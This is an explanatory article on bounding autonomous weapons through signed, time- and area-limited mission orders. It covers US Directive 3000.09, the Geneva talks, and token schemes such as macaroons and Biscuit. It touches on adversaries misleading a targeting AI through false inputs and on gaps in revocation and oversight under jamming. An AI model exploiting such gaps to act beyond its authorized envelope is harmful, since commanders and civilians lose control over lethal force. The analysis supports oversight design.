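# Time- and scope-limited authorization for autonomous military operations

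## Why commanders approve missions rather than single shots

Time- and scope-limited authorization is a method of controlling weapons that can find and attack targets without a human decision about each shot. A commander approves a bounded mission before it begins. The order specifies an area, a time period, the kinds of target the weapons may attack and the civilian harm the commander will accept. It also lists the situations in which a weapon must stop and get a new decision. In the digital version, the order is a signed message that a computer on the weapon checks before every attack.

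For decades, warship crews have similarly set rules for automatic air defence in advance, mainly because an incoming missile leaves them so little time to react.

### Thirty seconds

The curve of the Earth limits how far away a ship's radar can detect a low-flying missile. For an antenna at height h, the distance to the horizon is roughly √(2Rh), where R is about 8,500 km (more than the Earth's real radius, because the atmosphere bends radar waves downward). An antenna 17 m above the water has its horizon at 17 km. A missile flying 6 m above the waves comes into view about 10 km beyond that, so the radar first detects it at about 27 km. At 900 m/s, the missile covers that distance in about 30 seconds.

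These numbers are realistic. RANE's *The Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile Threat* (2008) describes a Russian missile, the SS-N-27 "Sizzler", whose last stage flies at Mach 3 about 20 feet above the sea and covers the final 10 miles in just over 20 seconds. That is 800 to 900 m/s, depending on whether the miles are statute or nautical.

The ship's equipment uses up much of the half minute. In this illustration, the radar and its computers need 6 seconds to turn the first echoes into a steady track, and the ship's interceptor, also averaging 900 m/s, must meet the missile at least 5 km away. The missile reaches that point after about 24 seconds. The interceptor takes 5 to 6 seconds to get there, so it must launch by second 19. That leaves about 13 seconds for a person to look at the track, judge it and approve the shot, with no time allowed for a second interceptor if the first one misses. An officer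 at the console might manage this, but a superior ashore could not, because they would need a briefing first.

Faster missiles would leave none of the 13 seconds. HigherGov's copy of an April 2021 US Navy call for research proposals, *Extending the Surveillance Horizon for Improved Ship Self-Defense Against Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, gives a worst case of 10 seconds between the radar horizon and impact. A missile covering 27 km in that time would be traveling at 2,700 m/s, and on the assumptions above, the interceptor would have to launch before the radar had finished forming a track.

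Naval engineers responded by moving the human decision to before the attack. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) argued that operators should manage the weapons through rules set beforehand, which naval engineers call "doctrine", instead of trying to react in real time. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) illustrates this with a fictional night attack taken from a Navy planning document. Early in the evening, hours before the attack, the officers on watch enter the self-defence rules for their ships. When the missiles come, the officers approve the first engagements themselves and then let the system make the last kills in fully automatic mode. One ship outside the data network survives because its system fires without waiting for anybody. The story shows what the designers wanted but is not evidence of how well the system performs.

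### Jammed links and simultaneous targets

The 30-second argument applies to defence and does not carry over directly to loitering munitions, which are flying weapons that wait over an area and dive on a target that the weapon or its operator selects. These weapons can circle for a long time, so nobody has to decide within seconds. The pressure to approve attacks in advance comes instead from the radio link and the number of targets.

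A remote operator can approve a shot only if the weapon can send images and receive the approval, and an enemy with jammers will try to block both. Manufacturers have responded by building weapons that keep working after the link fails. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it operates where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could fly on and detonate after losing the signal. If the link is likely to fail, the last reliable chance for a person to decide may come before launch.

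Even when the link holds, one person may have too many targets to review in time. Ousborne noted that French and Swedish manufacturers advertised anti-ship missiles that could arrive almost together, because the attacker could adjust their thrust or send them by different routes. A single officer facing four such missiles would have to divide the 13 seconds among them, leaving about three for each. An attacker's staff can face the same problem. If a careful review of one target takes two minutes and twelve munitions each report a target at the same moment, a lone reviewer reaches the last one after 22 minutes. By then, the crew of a mobile radar may have switched it off or driven it away.

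The reviewer could go faster, but would exercise less judgment. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote the United States as telling the international expert group on autonomous weapons that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgment over the use of force. The observation is sound, but it supports advance approval less than it may seem to, because a commander can also sign a mission order without exercising judgment.

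In an attack mission, a commander who distrusts advance approval can instead have the weapon abort unless a human approves the particular target. An attacker who waits too long for that decision usually loses an opportunity, which is serious if friendly aircraft are relying on the strike. A ship that waits too long to defend itself gets hit. The case for approving whole missions therefore comes closer to physical necessity for defensive weapons, while for offensive weapons it rests on the military harm of missed strikes.

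### The signed order and the check

In the digital version, a *mission envelope* is the set of limits (area, time, target class, number of attacks, permitted harm) within which a weapon may act without a new human decision. An *authorization token* is a digitally signed message that states the envelope and that the machine checks before it acts. An *escalation gate* is a condition under which the machine must stop and obtain a new human decision. An attack that meets a gate may still go ahead if a person approves it, but an attack that would break a limit is forbidden.

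A digital signature uses two matching keys, which are very large numbers. The signer keeps one key secret and gives the other, the public key, to everyone who will need to check messages. A program combines the message with the secret key to produce the signature, a string of digits. A second program takes the message, the signature and the public key and returns "valid" or "invalid". If someone changes one character of the message, for example from 06:00 to 08:00, the result is "invalid", and without the secret key nobody can in practice compute a new signature that passes. The check requires no radio contact, so if technicians load the public key before launch, the weapon can verify its orders under complete jamming.

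A valid signature proves that someone with access to the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not identify the signer, since a thief with the key can produce the same signature. It also does not prove that the commander read the order, that the order is lawful, that the intelligence behind it was right, or that the order still stands. A token's signature remains valid after the order has lapsed, so the token has to state its own period of validity. A signature also cannot stop a weapon from firing if the software ignores an "invalid" result.

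The token check belongs between the "control" and "engage" stages of a combat system. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) sorts a warship's equipment into three groups. "Detect" components find and track objects, "control" components identify them and decide whether to engage, and "engage" components schedule and carry out the shot. Before the system has selected a target, it has no target class, position or civilian estimate to compare with the envelope. After release, the comparison comes too late. For a loitering munition, release means the dive, and a careful design would repeat the check until the last moment at which the munition can still pull away, because a dive that starts seconds before 06:00 may end after it.

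Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, adds that the check should run outside the AI system that proposes the attack, preferably with hardware the AI cannot control, because an enemy who can feed false inputs to an AI model can often also mislead it about what it is allowed to do. He also wants the weapon to abort when authorization is missing, so that a lack of response never counts as permission. He presents these as requirements and does not report any tests of them.

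### An invented mission

The following mission is invented. Its closest real parallel is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that, as Just Security notes, could detect and destroy radar emitters from the early 1990s. A commander signs a token for twelve loitering munitions, which may attack air-defence radars under these conditions:

| Condition | Value | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Area | a box of 10 by 8 km | the munition's true position and the target's |
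| Time | 02:00 to 06:00 | a correct clock |
| Target class | air-defence radars | recognition by the munition's sensors |
| Number | at most eight attacks in total | a count across all twelve munitions |
| Permitted harm | no attack with an estimated civilian toll above two | a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of civilian harm made before the strike |
| Escalation gate | anything within 500 m of a listed protected site goes to a human | an up-to-date list of sites |

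Suppose that at 03:10 a munition finds an air-defence radar well inside the box, more than a kilometre from any listed site, with an estimated civilian toll of zero. It may attack. If the same radar were 400 m from a listed hospital, the munition would have to refer the case to a human, and could not attack if its link were jammed. If the estimated toll were three, the attack would be prohibited wherever the radar stood.

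The commander has accepted more harm than the order suggests at first glance. Eight attacks with an estimated toll of two each would have a combined forecast toll of 16, and every one of them would be within the envelope. The gate covers little of the box. A circle with a radius of 500 m has an area of about 0.8 square kilometres, or one per cent of the box, so even ten listed sites whose circles did not overlap would put only about a tenth of the box under human referral.

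US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. These munitions would count as autonomous under that definition. How much control the commander keeps over them depends on the answers to four questions.

A machine can check some of these limits much more reliably than others. Munitions that have lost contact with one another cannot enforce the limit of eight attacks unless planners divided the attacks among them before launch. Target class is even harder to check. Oktenli's outside check can compare a label with the token, but the label comes from the munition's own recognition software. If that software mistakes a civilian weather radar for a military one, the target will pass the check.

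What the commander knew when approving a mission may be out of date by the time of the attack. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval covers searching for them one by one. In the invented mission, the gap between approval and attack can exceed four hours, since the commander signs before 02:00 and the last attack may come just before 06:00. The commander has approved a kind of target and may never have seen any of the eight radars.

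Revocation, or cancelling an authorization before it expires, works only if the message reaches the machine. The jamming that made advance approval attractive also blocks the cancellation. If the commander learns at 03:00 that refugees have moved into the authorized area, and no signal gets through, the munitions remain authorized to attack for three more hours.

Staying inside the limit does not guarantee that a mission serves its purpose. Oktenli warns that a series of individually permissible steps can add up to serious harm, and that checking each step alone will miss it. Permissible steps can also achieve nothing useful. Suppose the commander wants the radars destroyed so that aircraft can cross the box safely. The munitions could use all eight attacks on radars far from the aircraft's route and leave the dangerous ones standing, without breaking any condition in the token.

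## What US policy and the Geneva talks require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions. It requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

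### The timeframe-and-area clause

This nearly describes a mission envelope with an escalation gate. Suppose one of the twelve munitions in the invented mission finds a radar at 05:58 and needs three minutes to reach it. It cannot finish before 06:00, so it has to break off or request operator input, and if an enemy is jamming the link, it has to break off. The clause also covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which could include the limit of eight attacks, the ceiling on civilian harm and the 500 m gate around protected sites.

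However, the clause governs how engineers build and test the weapon. It does not require the commander to write anything down, so a spoken instruction would be enough. The directive also does not require a signed message or a separate computer to check it, so a manufacturer could comply with a timer and a map boundary inside the weapon's own software, an arrangement Oktenli warns against.

The directive sets no maximum area or duration. A box of 80 square kilometres open for four hours is acceptable if the commander intends it, and so in principle is a box of 8,000 square kilometres open for a month. The glossary does not define "engagement". For a loitering munition, the term could mean a single dive or the whole four-hour search, so it is unclear which of these the munition has to complete by 06:00.

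The word "intentions" is ambiguous once the weapon is in the air. A commander who hears at 03:00 about the refugees in the box no longer wants an attack there. An attack at 03:30 is still consistent with the commander's intentions if the clause means the intentions at launch, but not if it means the commander's current wishes, which can't be sent to a jammed munition. The directive separately adopts a set of ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. That helps with a malfunction, but not with a munition that attacks an authorized radar beside a refugee column, because its designers intended it to attack such radars.

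### Why the target class matters most

A definition in the directive's glossary restricts the hypothetical mission more than the limits on time and area do. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. According to Just Security, it is unclear how tightly bound such a group must be, and the definition does leave open whether a scattered formation still counts. But under the glossary, neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank or aircraft counts as a specific target group.

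The twelve munitions are autonomous weapons and need a senior review because "air-defence radars" is a general class. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The third member is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The first panel verifies that the design can keep engagements within the intended time and area. If the commander's staff instead picked out eight particular radars from the previous evening's images, and the munitions attacked only those, the attack would be semi-autonomous. A weapon built only for such attacks would need no senior review.

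The review covers a type of weapon, not each mission. Once the officials have approved the munition for hunting radars, a commander can sign successive envelopes without another review, as long as the targets, surroundings and software do not differ substantially from what the officials approved.

Automatic ship defence needs no senior review if an operator can step in and the targets are equipment, not people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to mines, which are covered by treaties of 1907 and 1996. It also contains no list of forbidden weapons. When the department issued it, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

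### The ordered update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. As of early December the Pentagon appears not to have published an update. It may have issued one internally, so outsiders cannot be sure that the timeframe-and-area clause is still in force as written in 2023.

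The memorandum does not mention hours, areas or kinds of target. It calls for an update that respects the chain of command and fits the administration's general AI policy, but two parts of that policy are in tension. One calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while the other requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a loitering munition while its communications are jammed, so the definition, taken literally, would count against any mission in which the weapons are expected to lose contact. Those are the missions for which advance approval is most useful. A new directive could address this by treating the weapon's onboard check against its orders as the corrective action, but that check cannot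 account for new information that reaches only the commander.

The same memorandum requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on. An enemy could try to disable a weapon by faking a commander's order to cancel its mission, so the weapon would need to verify a cancellation as carefully as it verifies the original order.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a published letter against a hurried revision that shortens testing or reduces the room for human judgment. Testing matters to the clause because it is how the department establishes that a weapon will stop at the edge of its box. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that an updated definition should cover the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets as well as the drone that delivers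 the explosive. Under the 2023 wording, if such software proposed eight particular radars and an operator accepted the list with a click, the munitions could count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review, even though the software had done nearly all the selecting.

### Targeting doctrine and the new command

In April 2026, two months before the memorandum, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to strike. The Pentagon did not publish the text, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carries its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force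 to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also notes serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines.

The doctrine's wording about complete autonomy is a forecast and gives commanders no new permission. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is in tension with the doctrine, but both can be true because the Pentagon was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. Monitoring also differs from approving an envelope, because a monitor watches the machine act and can interrupt it, which requires a working link. The commander of the invented mission may see nothing between launch and 06:00.

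Congress has so far focused mainly on organization. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would authorize a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. As of October, the provision existed only in the Senate's draft. It would determine who buys and tests autonomous weapons, but it does not address the size of an authorization envelope. The testing authority still matters because a command that exists to field these weapons would also help judge whether they stay within their limits.

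On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered work on a similar body, the Autonomous Warfare Command, without waiting for legislation. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the planners intend to name its first commander by 7 January 2027 and have it operating by 1 October 2027. According to their memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress passes no legislation.

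### What the auditors found

The directive requires AI in autonomous weapons to follow the department's 2022 plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on the plan's progress on 14 October 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts remained incomplete in April 2026. The division responsible had filled three of its ten authorized posts, and the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

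GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including automatic target recognition. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

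GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 AI uses in the department as of February, so the ten projects are a small selection. Some were at an early stage, most teams had taken at least initial steps, and identifying a risk is what a competent team should do. Several of the projects are surveillance or planning tools, to which the directive on weapons would not apply. The three "don't know" answers are the most troubling results. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the directive requires a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and data. An envelope that was safe in testing can become unsafe when the enemy fields a new radar or the recognition software is updated, and without monitoring the next commander to sign an order will not know.

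### The Red Cross limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, proposed stricter rules in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately understand and predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also recommended limiting the situations in which they are used, for example to places without civilians, and requiring human supervisors who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

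| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Red Cross position (2021) | Invented mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | a general class needs senior review | no people; for example, only objects that are military by nature | air-defence radars |
| Time and area | whatever the commander intends | limited, with no figures | 02:00 to 06:00, in a box of 10 by 8 km |
| Scale | no separate limit | limited, with no figure | at most eight attacks |
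| Civilians nearby | care under the law of war | for example, use only where there are none | an estimated toll of up to two per attack |
| Supervision | a way to deactivate a misbehaving AI system | effective supervision and timely deactivation | none while the enemy jams the link |

The hypothetical mission could satisfy the directive if the senior officials had approved the munition. It would be harder to reconcile with the Red Cross position, even though it targets radars rather than people, because it allows civilian deaths in an area with hospitals and nobody can recall the munitions during jamming. A commander could fix the first problem by permitting no civilian deaths and choosing an unpopulated area. The recall problem is harder to fix, since a munition that always keeps its communications link hardly needs advance approval.

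### The Geneva text and the November conference

States have negotiated over autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Their Group of Governmental Experts agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the scale of a weapon's operation. These limits nearly match the Red Cross list, but the words "when necessary" leave states a great deal of freedom. Later drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the US term, "judgement", with "control", the term preferred by critics of the US wording.

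Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The final report sets out elements for a possible instrument and leaves the instrument's legal form open. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to use the review conference in November to begin one year of negotiations on a binding protocol.

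The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with such weapons, was among the states that supported or could accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

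New treaty limits on the time and scope of an authorization are therefore unlikely before 2028, and even then any one of the 128 parties could block them because decisions require consensus. In the meantime, the existing law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions.

### Is an approved envelope enough?

All sides accept that commanders should limit autonomous weapons, but they disagree on whether a decision about the limits can serve as the human decision about an attack. The difficulty is that the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

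The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and has refused to specify the level. Just Security cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the environment. A warship under missile attack and a patrol in a city call for different rules. On this view, a commander who signs an envelope can exercise enough judgment, and perhaps more than an operator who approves each shot. Before 02:00 the commander has recent images, a lawyer, a forecast of civilian harm and time to refuse. An operator who faces twelve requests at once may press the button by reflex.

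This is a good argument against hurried approvals, but a weaker argument that approving each target is impractical. A force that can properly review only three targets can launch three munitions instead of twelve, though it will destroy fewer radars and its pilots may run more risk. The commander can also make the careful decision before launch and still keep a person on the link to make the final one. The commander has to choose between the two only where the link is likely to fail.

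A harder objection is that the token in the invented mission does not account for military advantage. Under the rule of proportionality, the expected civilian harm of an attack must not be excessive compared with the military advantage expected from it. The token only caps the estimated civilian deaths at two, so a munition may kill two civilians to destroy either a modern radar beside the aircraft's route or an obsolete one in a far corner of the box, though a person who looked at the obsolete radar would probably refuse.

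Defenders of advance approval can answer that the commander already made this comparison by judging that any radar in the box was worth the permitted harm. If that is untrue of some radars, the commander should draw a smaller box or set the permitted harm at zero. Gunners also fire at places they cannot see, and they cannot call a shell back if someone walks into the target area. The comparison with artillery is fair up to a point, but a shell lands within a minute or two, while the facts behind the hypothetical mission may be more than four hours old. How long the authorization lasts is therefore central, and neither the directive nor the Red Cross position gives a number for it.

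The two sides also count attacks differently. A human who signs off on a mission with eight dives has approved one attack if the whole mission counts as an attack, or eight if each dive does. The Red Cross wants limits that allow human judgment about a specific attack, which fits better with counting each dive. The directive doesn't define "engagement", so it allows either reading.

Human Rights Watch and its allies have long asked for "meaningful human control". Just Security considers that phrase as ambiguous as the American one, and rightly, since an official could cite the invented mission's table of limits as proof of meaningful control. The campaigners respond by seeking legal prohibitions and restrictions, so that the state using the weapon does not decide alone how much control is enough. The United States would object that a fixed rule will be wrong in some unforeseen situations,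 but its own directive contains fixed rules, including the exception for ship defence, so an international text could presumably contain some too.

The campaigners' case is strongest for weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross both want to ban these weapons entirely, but would permit some autonomous attacks on objects under restrictions. A military radar is still a military radar whatever its crew intends, but the law protects soldiers from the moment they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A commander cannot determine in advance whether a particular soldier will be trying to surrender when the weapon attacks, and a sensor may not recognize the attempt. Human operators also miss surrenders, and defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that a machine could wait longer before firing because it does not fear for its own life. That is possible, but the machine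 would have to recognize surrender reliably, and limiting where, when and at which classes of target it may fire does not give it that ability.

The distinction between people and objects is not always clear, because a munition that destroys a radar may also kill the soldiers inside the cabin. Still, US policy already makes a similar distinction. The directive's exceptions for automatic defence cover only materiel targets, so the senior officials must review any weapon that selects and attacks people on its own, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review.

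## Macaroons and other tokens that can only be narrowed

A commander often gives an order to a machine through other people. In the invented mission, the commander might sign for the whole night and leave a subordinate to choose the hour. An ordinary signed message does not allow this, because any change to its text makes the signature invalid. The subordinate would have to send the order back up for a new signature. The chain of command needs a token that subordinates can make stricter without asking anyone, but cannot make looser. Computer scientists call making a token stricter in this way *attenuation*. Each condition written into the token is a *caveat*, and every caveat must hold for the token to be valid.

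*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) described a simple way to build such a token. Four of the six authors worked at Google, and the group wanted people to be able to share files safely between unrelated web services. The name is a play on "cookies", the small pieces of data that websites use to recognize a logged-in user.

### How the chain works

A macaroon relies on HMAC, a standard calculation that takes a secret key and a message and returns a string of fixed length, for example 128 bits. Anyone with the same key and message gets the same string. Without the key, nobody can in practice produce the string, and the string does not reveal the key. HMAC uses the same secret key to produce the string and to check it, unlike the digital signatures described earlier, which use one key for signing and another for checking.

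The issuer chooses a secret root key K and gives the token an identifier, id. The first signature is

sig₀ = HMAC(K, id)

and each caveat then produces a new signature, with the previous signature serving as the key:

sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The finished token contains the identifier, the caveats in order and only the last signature.

Whoever holds the token therefore has the key needed to add another caveat. To remove the last caveat, the holder would need the previous signature, and there is no practical way to recover an HMAC key from its result. Guessing is also impractical, because a computer that tried a billion values a second would take about 10²² years to try every 128-bit string.

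The verifier uses K to repeat the calculation from the identifier through the last caveat and compares the result with the token's signature. If someone has deleted, edited or reordered a caveat, the values differ and the verifier rejects the token. If they match, the verifier still has to test each caveat against the facts, because a matching signature proves only that the text is intact.

### The invented mission as a macaroon

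The commander's computer builds the order one caveat at a time. A subordinate later adds the last line.

| Step | Text | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | identifier of the order | sig₀ = HMAC(K, id) |
| 1 | the target is inside the box of 10 by 8 km | sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, caveat 1) |
| 2 | the time is between 02:00 and 06:00 | sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, caveat 2) |
| 3 | the target is an air-defence radar | sig₃ = HMAC(sig₂, caveat 3) |
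| 4 | fewer than eight attacks have taken place | sig₄ = HMAC(sig₃, caveat 4) |
| 5 | the estimated civilian toll is no more than two | sig₅ = HMAC(sig₄, caveat 5) |
| 6 | no listed protected site is within 500 m, or a human has approved | sig₆ = HMAC(sig₅, caveat 6) |
| 7 | the time is between 03:00 and 04:00 | sig₇ = HMAC(sig₆, caveat 7) |

The commander sends the subordinate the identifier, the first six caveats and sig₆. The subordinate computes sig₇ and loads the longer token into the munitions without contacting the commander or learning K. A radar that a munition finds at 03:10 passes both time caveats. A radar found at 04:30 passes the commander's but fails the subordinate's, so the munition may not attack it. If the subordinate had written "until 08:00", the munitions would still have to stop at 06:00, because the commander's caveat remains in force.

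This protection has two gaps. The new caveat restricts the munitions but not the subordinate who added it, who still has sig₆ and could load the commander's wider token at any time. It also has no effect on a munition that already carries the wider token, which can go on attacking under the older order. The subordinate therefore has to narrow the token before loading it. Afterwards, they would have to cancel the first order, which requires a message that reaches the munition.

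A macaroon with no caveats permits everything. Birgisson and colleagues' simplest example gives its holder access to an entire storage service. In the invented mission, a staff officer who forgot caveat 3 would have authorized attacks on any kind of target in the box. The munition's software should therefore reject any order missing a required kind of caveat. A similar problem arises when the machine gains new abilities. If a storage service adds a "delete" command, old macaroons that have no caveat about commands would permit deletion, so the inventors recommend that the service refuse it by default. A munition updated to recognize trucks would need the same precaution.

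### Approval from someone else

The verifier checks caveats 1 to 5 itself. Macaroons can also contain *third-party caveats*, which act as a cryptographic escalation gate because the verifier accepts them only with a separate proof from someone else.

Suppose a duty officer must approve any attack near a listed site. Before launch, the commander's computer generates a random key r. It encrypts one copy of r, together with the words "a human has approved this target", so that only the duty officer's station can decrypt it. It encrypts a second copy using sig₅, the token's latest signature at that point, as the key, and puts both copies in the caveat.

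At 03:10 a munition finds a radar 400 m from a listed hospital. It sends its images and the station's copy to the duty officer. If the officer approves, the station opens the copy and uses r as the root key of a second small macaroon, called a discharge. The munition's checking computer works through the main chain to sig₅, opens its own copy of r and uses it to verify the discharge. If jamming blocks the exchange, the munition gets no discharge and may not attack.

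The officer's reply also needs caveats, because without them it would satisfy the gate for every radar near every listed site until the order expired. In the web example, the approving service limits its discharge to one network address and a short period, which can be minutes or seconds. The duty officer could limit the approval to one set of coordinates and the next five minutes.

Caveat 6 also contains an "or", which the basic design does not support because every caveat on the list must hold. Birgisson and colleagues sketch an extension that would allow alternatives. The commander could instead issue two tokens that share the first five caveats. One would cover radars more than 500 m from any listed site, and the other would cover the rest and require a discharge. The subordinate would have to narrow both tokens. If they forgot the second, the munitions could still attack near hospitals,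 with approval, until 06:00.

The computer that checks the gate can recover r, so it could produce the officer's approval itself. This weakness is more serious in a weapon than on the web, where a service's operator has no reason to forge permission to open its own files. If the same computer on a munition ran both the targeting AI and the check, a fault or an intruder in that computer could produce the approval without the officer. Even a genuine discharge does not prove that the officer looked at the images.

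### Captured keys, copied orders and the ninth attack

A munition must hold the root key K to check a macaroon, and anyone who has K can write a new order. This poses little risk on the web, because the service that issues a macaroon also checks it, in its own data centre. But a munition can crash in enemy territory, and if all twelve shared one root key, an enemy who extracted it from the wreck could send the other eleven an order with no limit on area, time or target.

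Giving each munition its own key would limit the damage to the captured munition, but it would require twelve tokens instead of one. An investigator still could not use a valid order in a munition's memory to prove that the commander issued it, because anyone who can check a macaroon can also create one. The unit that loaded the keys could have written the order after the attack.

Public-key signatures deal with both problems. Their extra computing time hardly matters for a munition that attacks once, although it is the usual objection to them and does matter to a web company that answers millions of requests. Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC on a server processor and 27 microseconds for checking one signature made with RSA, a common public-key method. The token above needs eight HMACs, which take about 22 microseconds. The inventors of macaroons write that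 their design has no real advantage over older public-key systems beyond efficiency and ease of adoption.

Biscuit is a public-key token that, like a macaroon, can be narrowed by its holder. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Biscuit authentication and authorization token*, the issuer uses a private root key to sign a first block of text together with a new public key for the next block. Whoever holds the matching private key can add a block of further checks and sign it together with another new public key. Later blocks can restrict the rights in the first but cannot add to them. The munition needs only the root public key to check the chain, and an enemy who extracts that key can read orders but cannot forge them. A sample token takes up 249 bytes, or 385 after one narrowing, which is small enough for a poor radio link.

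Biscuit can also fix the gate. *Struct biscuit_auth::Biscuit*, a reference page for programmers, describes blocks that an outside party signs with its own private key. If the duty officer approved attacks this way, the munition could check the approval but not forge it. Biscuit is also actively maintained. The Eclipse Foundation lists a major release in June 2025 and a progress review in July 2026. Madden (2024) warned in *Macaroons*, a talk on the older design, that macaroons had no formal standard and that programmers did not much like the main software library. Allied forces would need an agreed format to check one another's orders.

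Public keys do not stop someone from copying a token. *Auth Biscuit*, the Haskell documentation, describes Biscuit as a bearer token, which works for whoever has it. A unit that intercepted the order could load it into a thirteenth munition that trusted the same root key. The copy would still permit only attacks on radars in the box before 06:00, but the commander would not know about the extra weapon.

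The remedy is to bind the token to a key that only the intended holder has. Birgisson and colleagues describe a caveat that requires a fresh message signed with a particular private key, and Madden notes that macaroons can carry a standard web field for the same purpose. The order could list the public keys of the twelve munitions. A thirteenth munition would then fail the check. However, an enemy who captured one of the twelve intact would also have its private key.

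A signature alone cannot enforce a limit on the number of attacks. The text of the order does not change when a munition acts on it, so the signature is as valid at the ninth attack as at the first. Some computer has to keep the count for caveat 4, and a munition that has destroyed itself in a dive cannot keep it for the others. If jamming separates all twelve munitions, each may read a count of zero. Unless planners divided the eight permitted attacks among the munitions before launch, twelve attacks could follow, with a combined forecast toll of 24 instead of 16.

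The one-way design also makes it harder for commanders to respond to unexpected targets. If a dangerous radar turns up 200 m outside the box, nobody below the issuer can extend the order. The commander has to sign a new token and get it to the munitions, which jamming may prevent. Commanders who expect this will be tempted to sign a larger box at the start and trust their subordinates to narrow it, and attenuation does not limit the size of that original grant.

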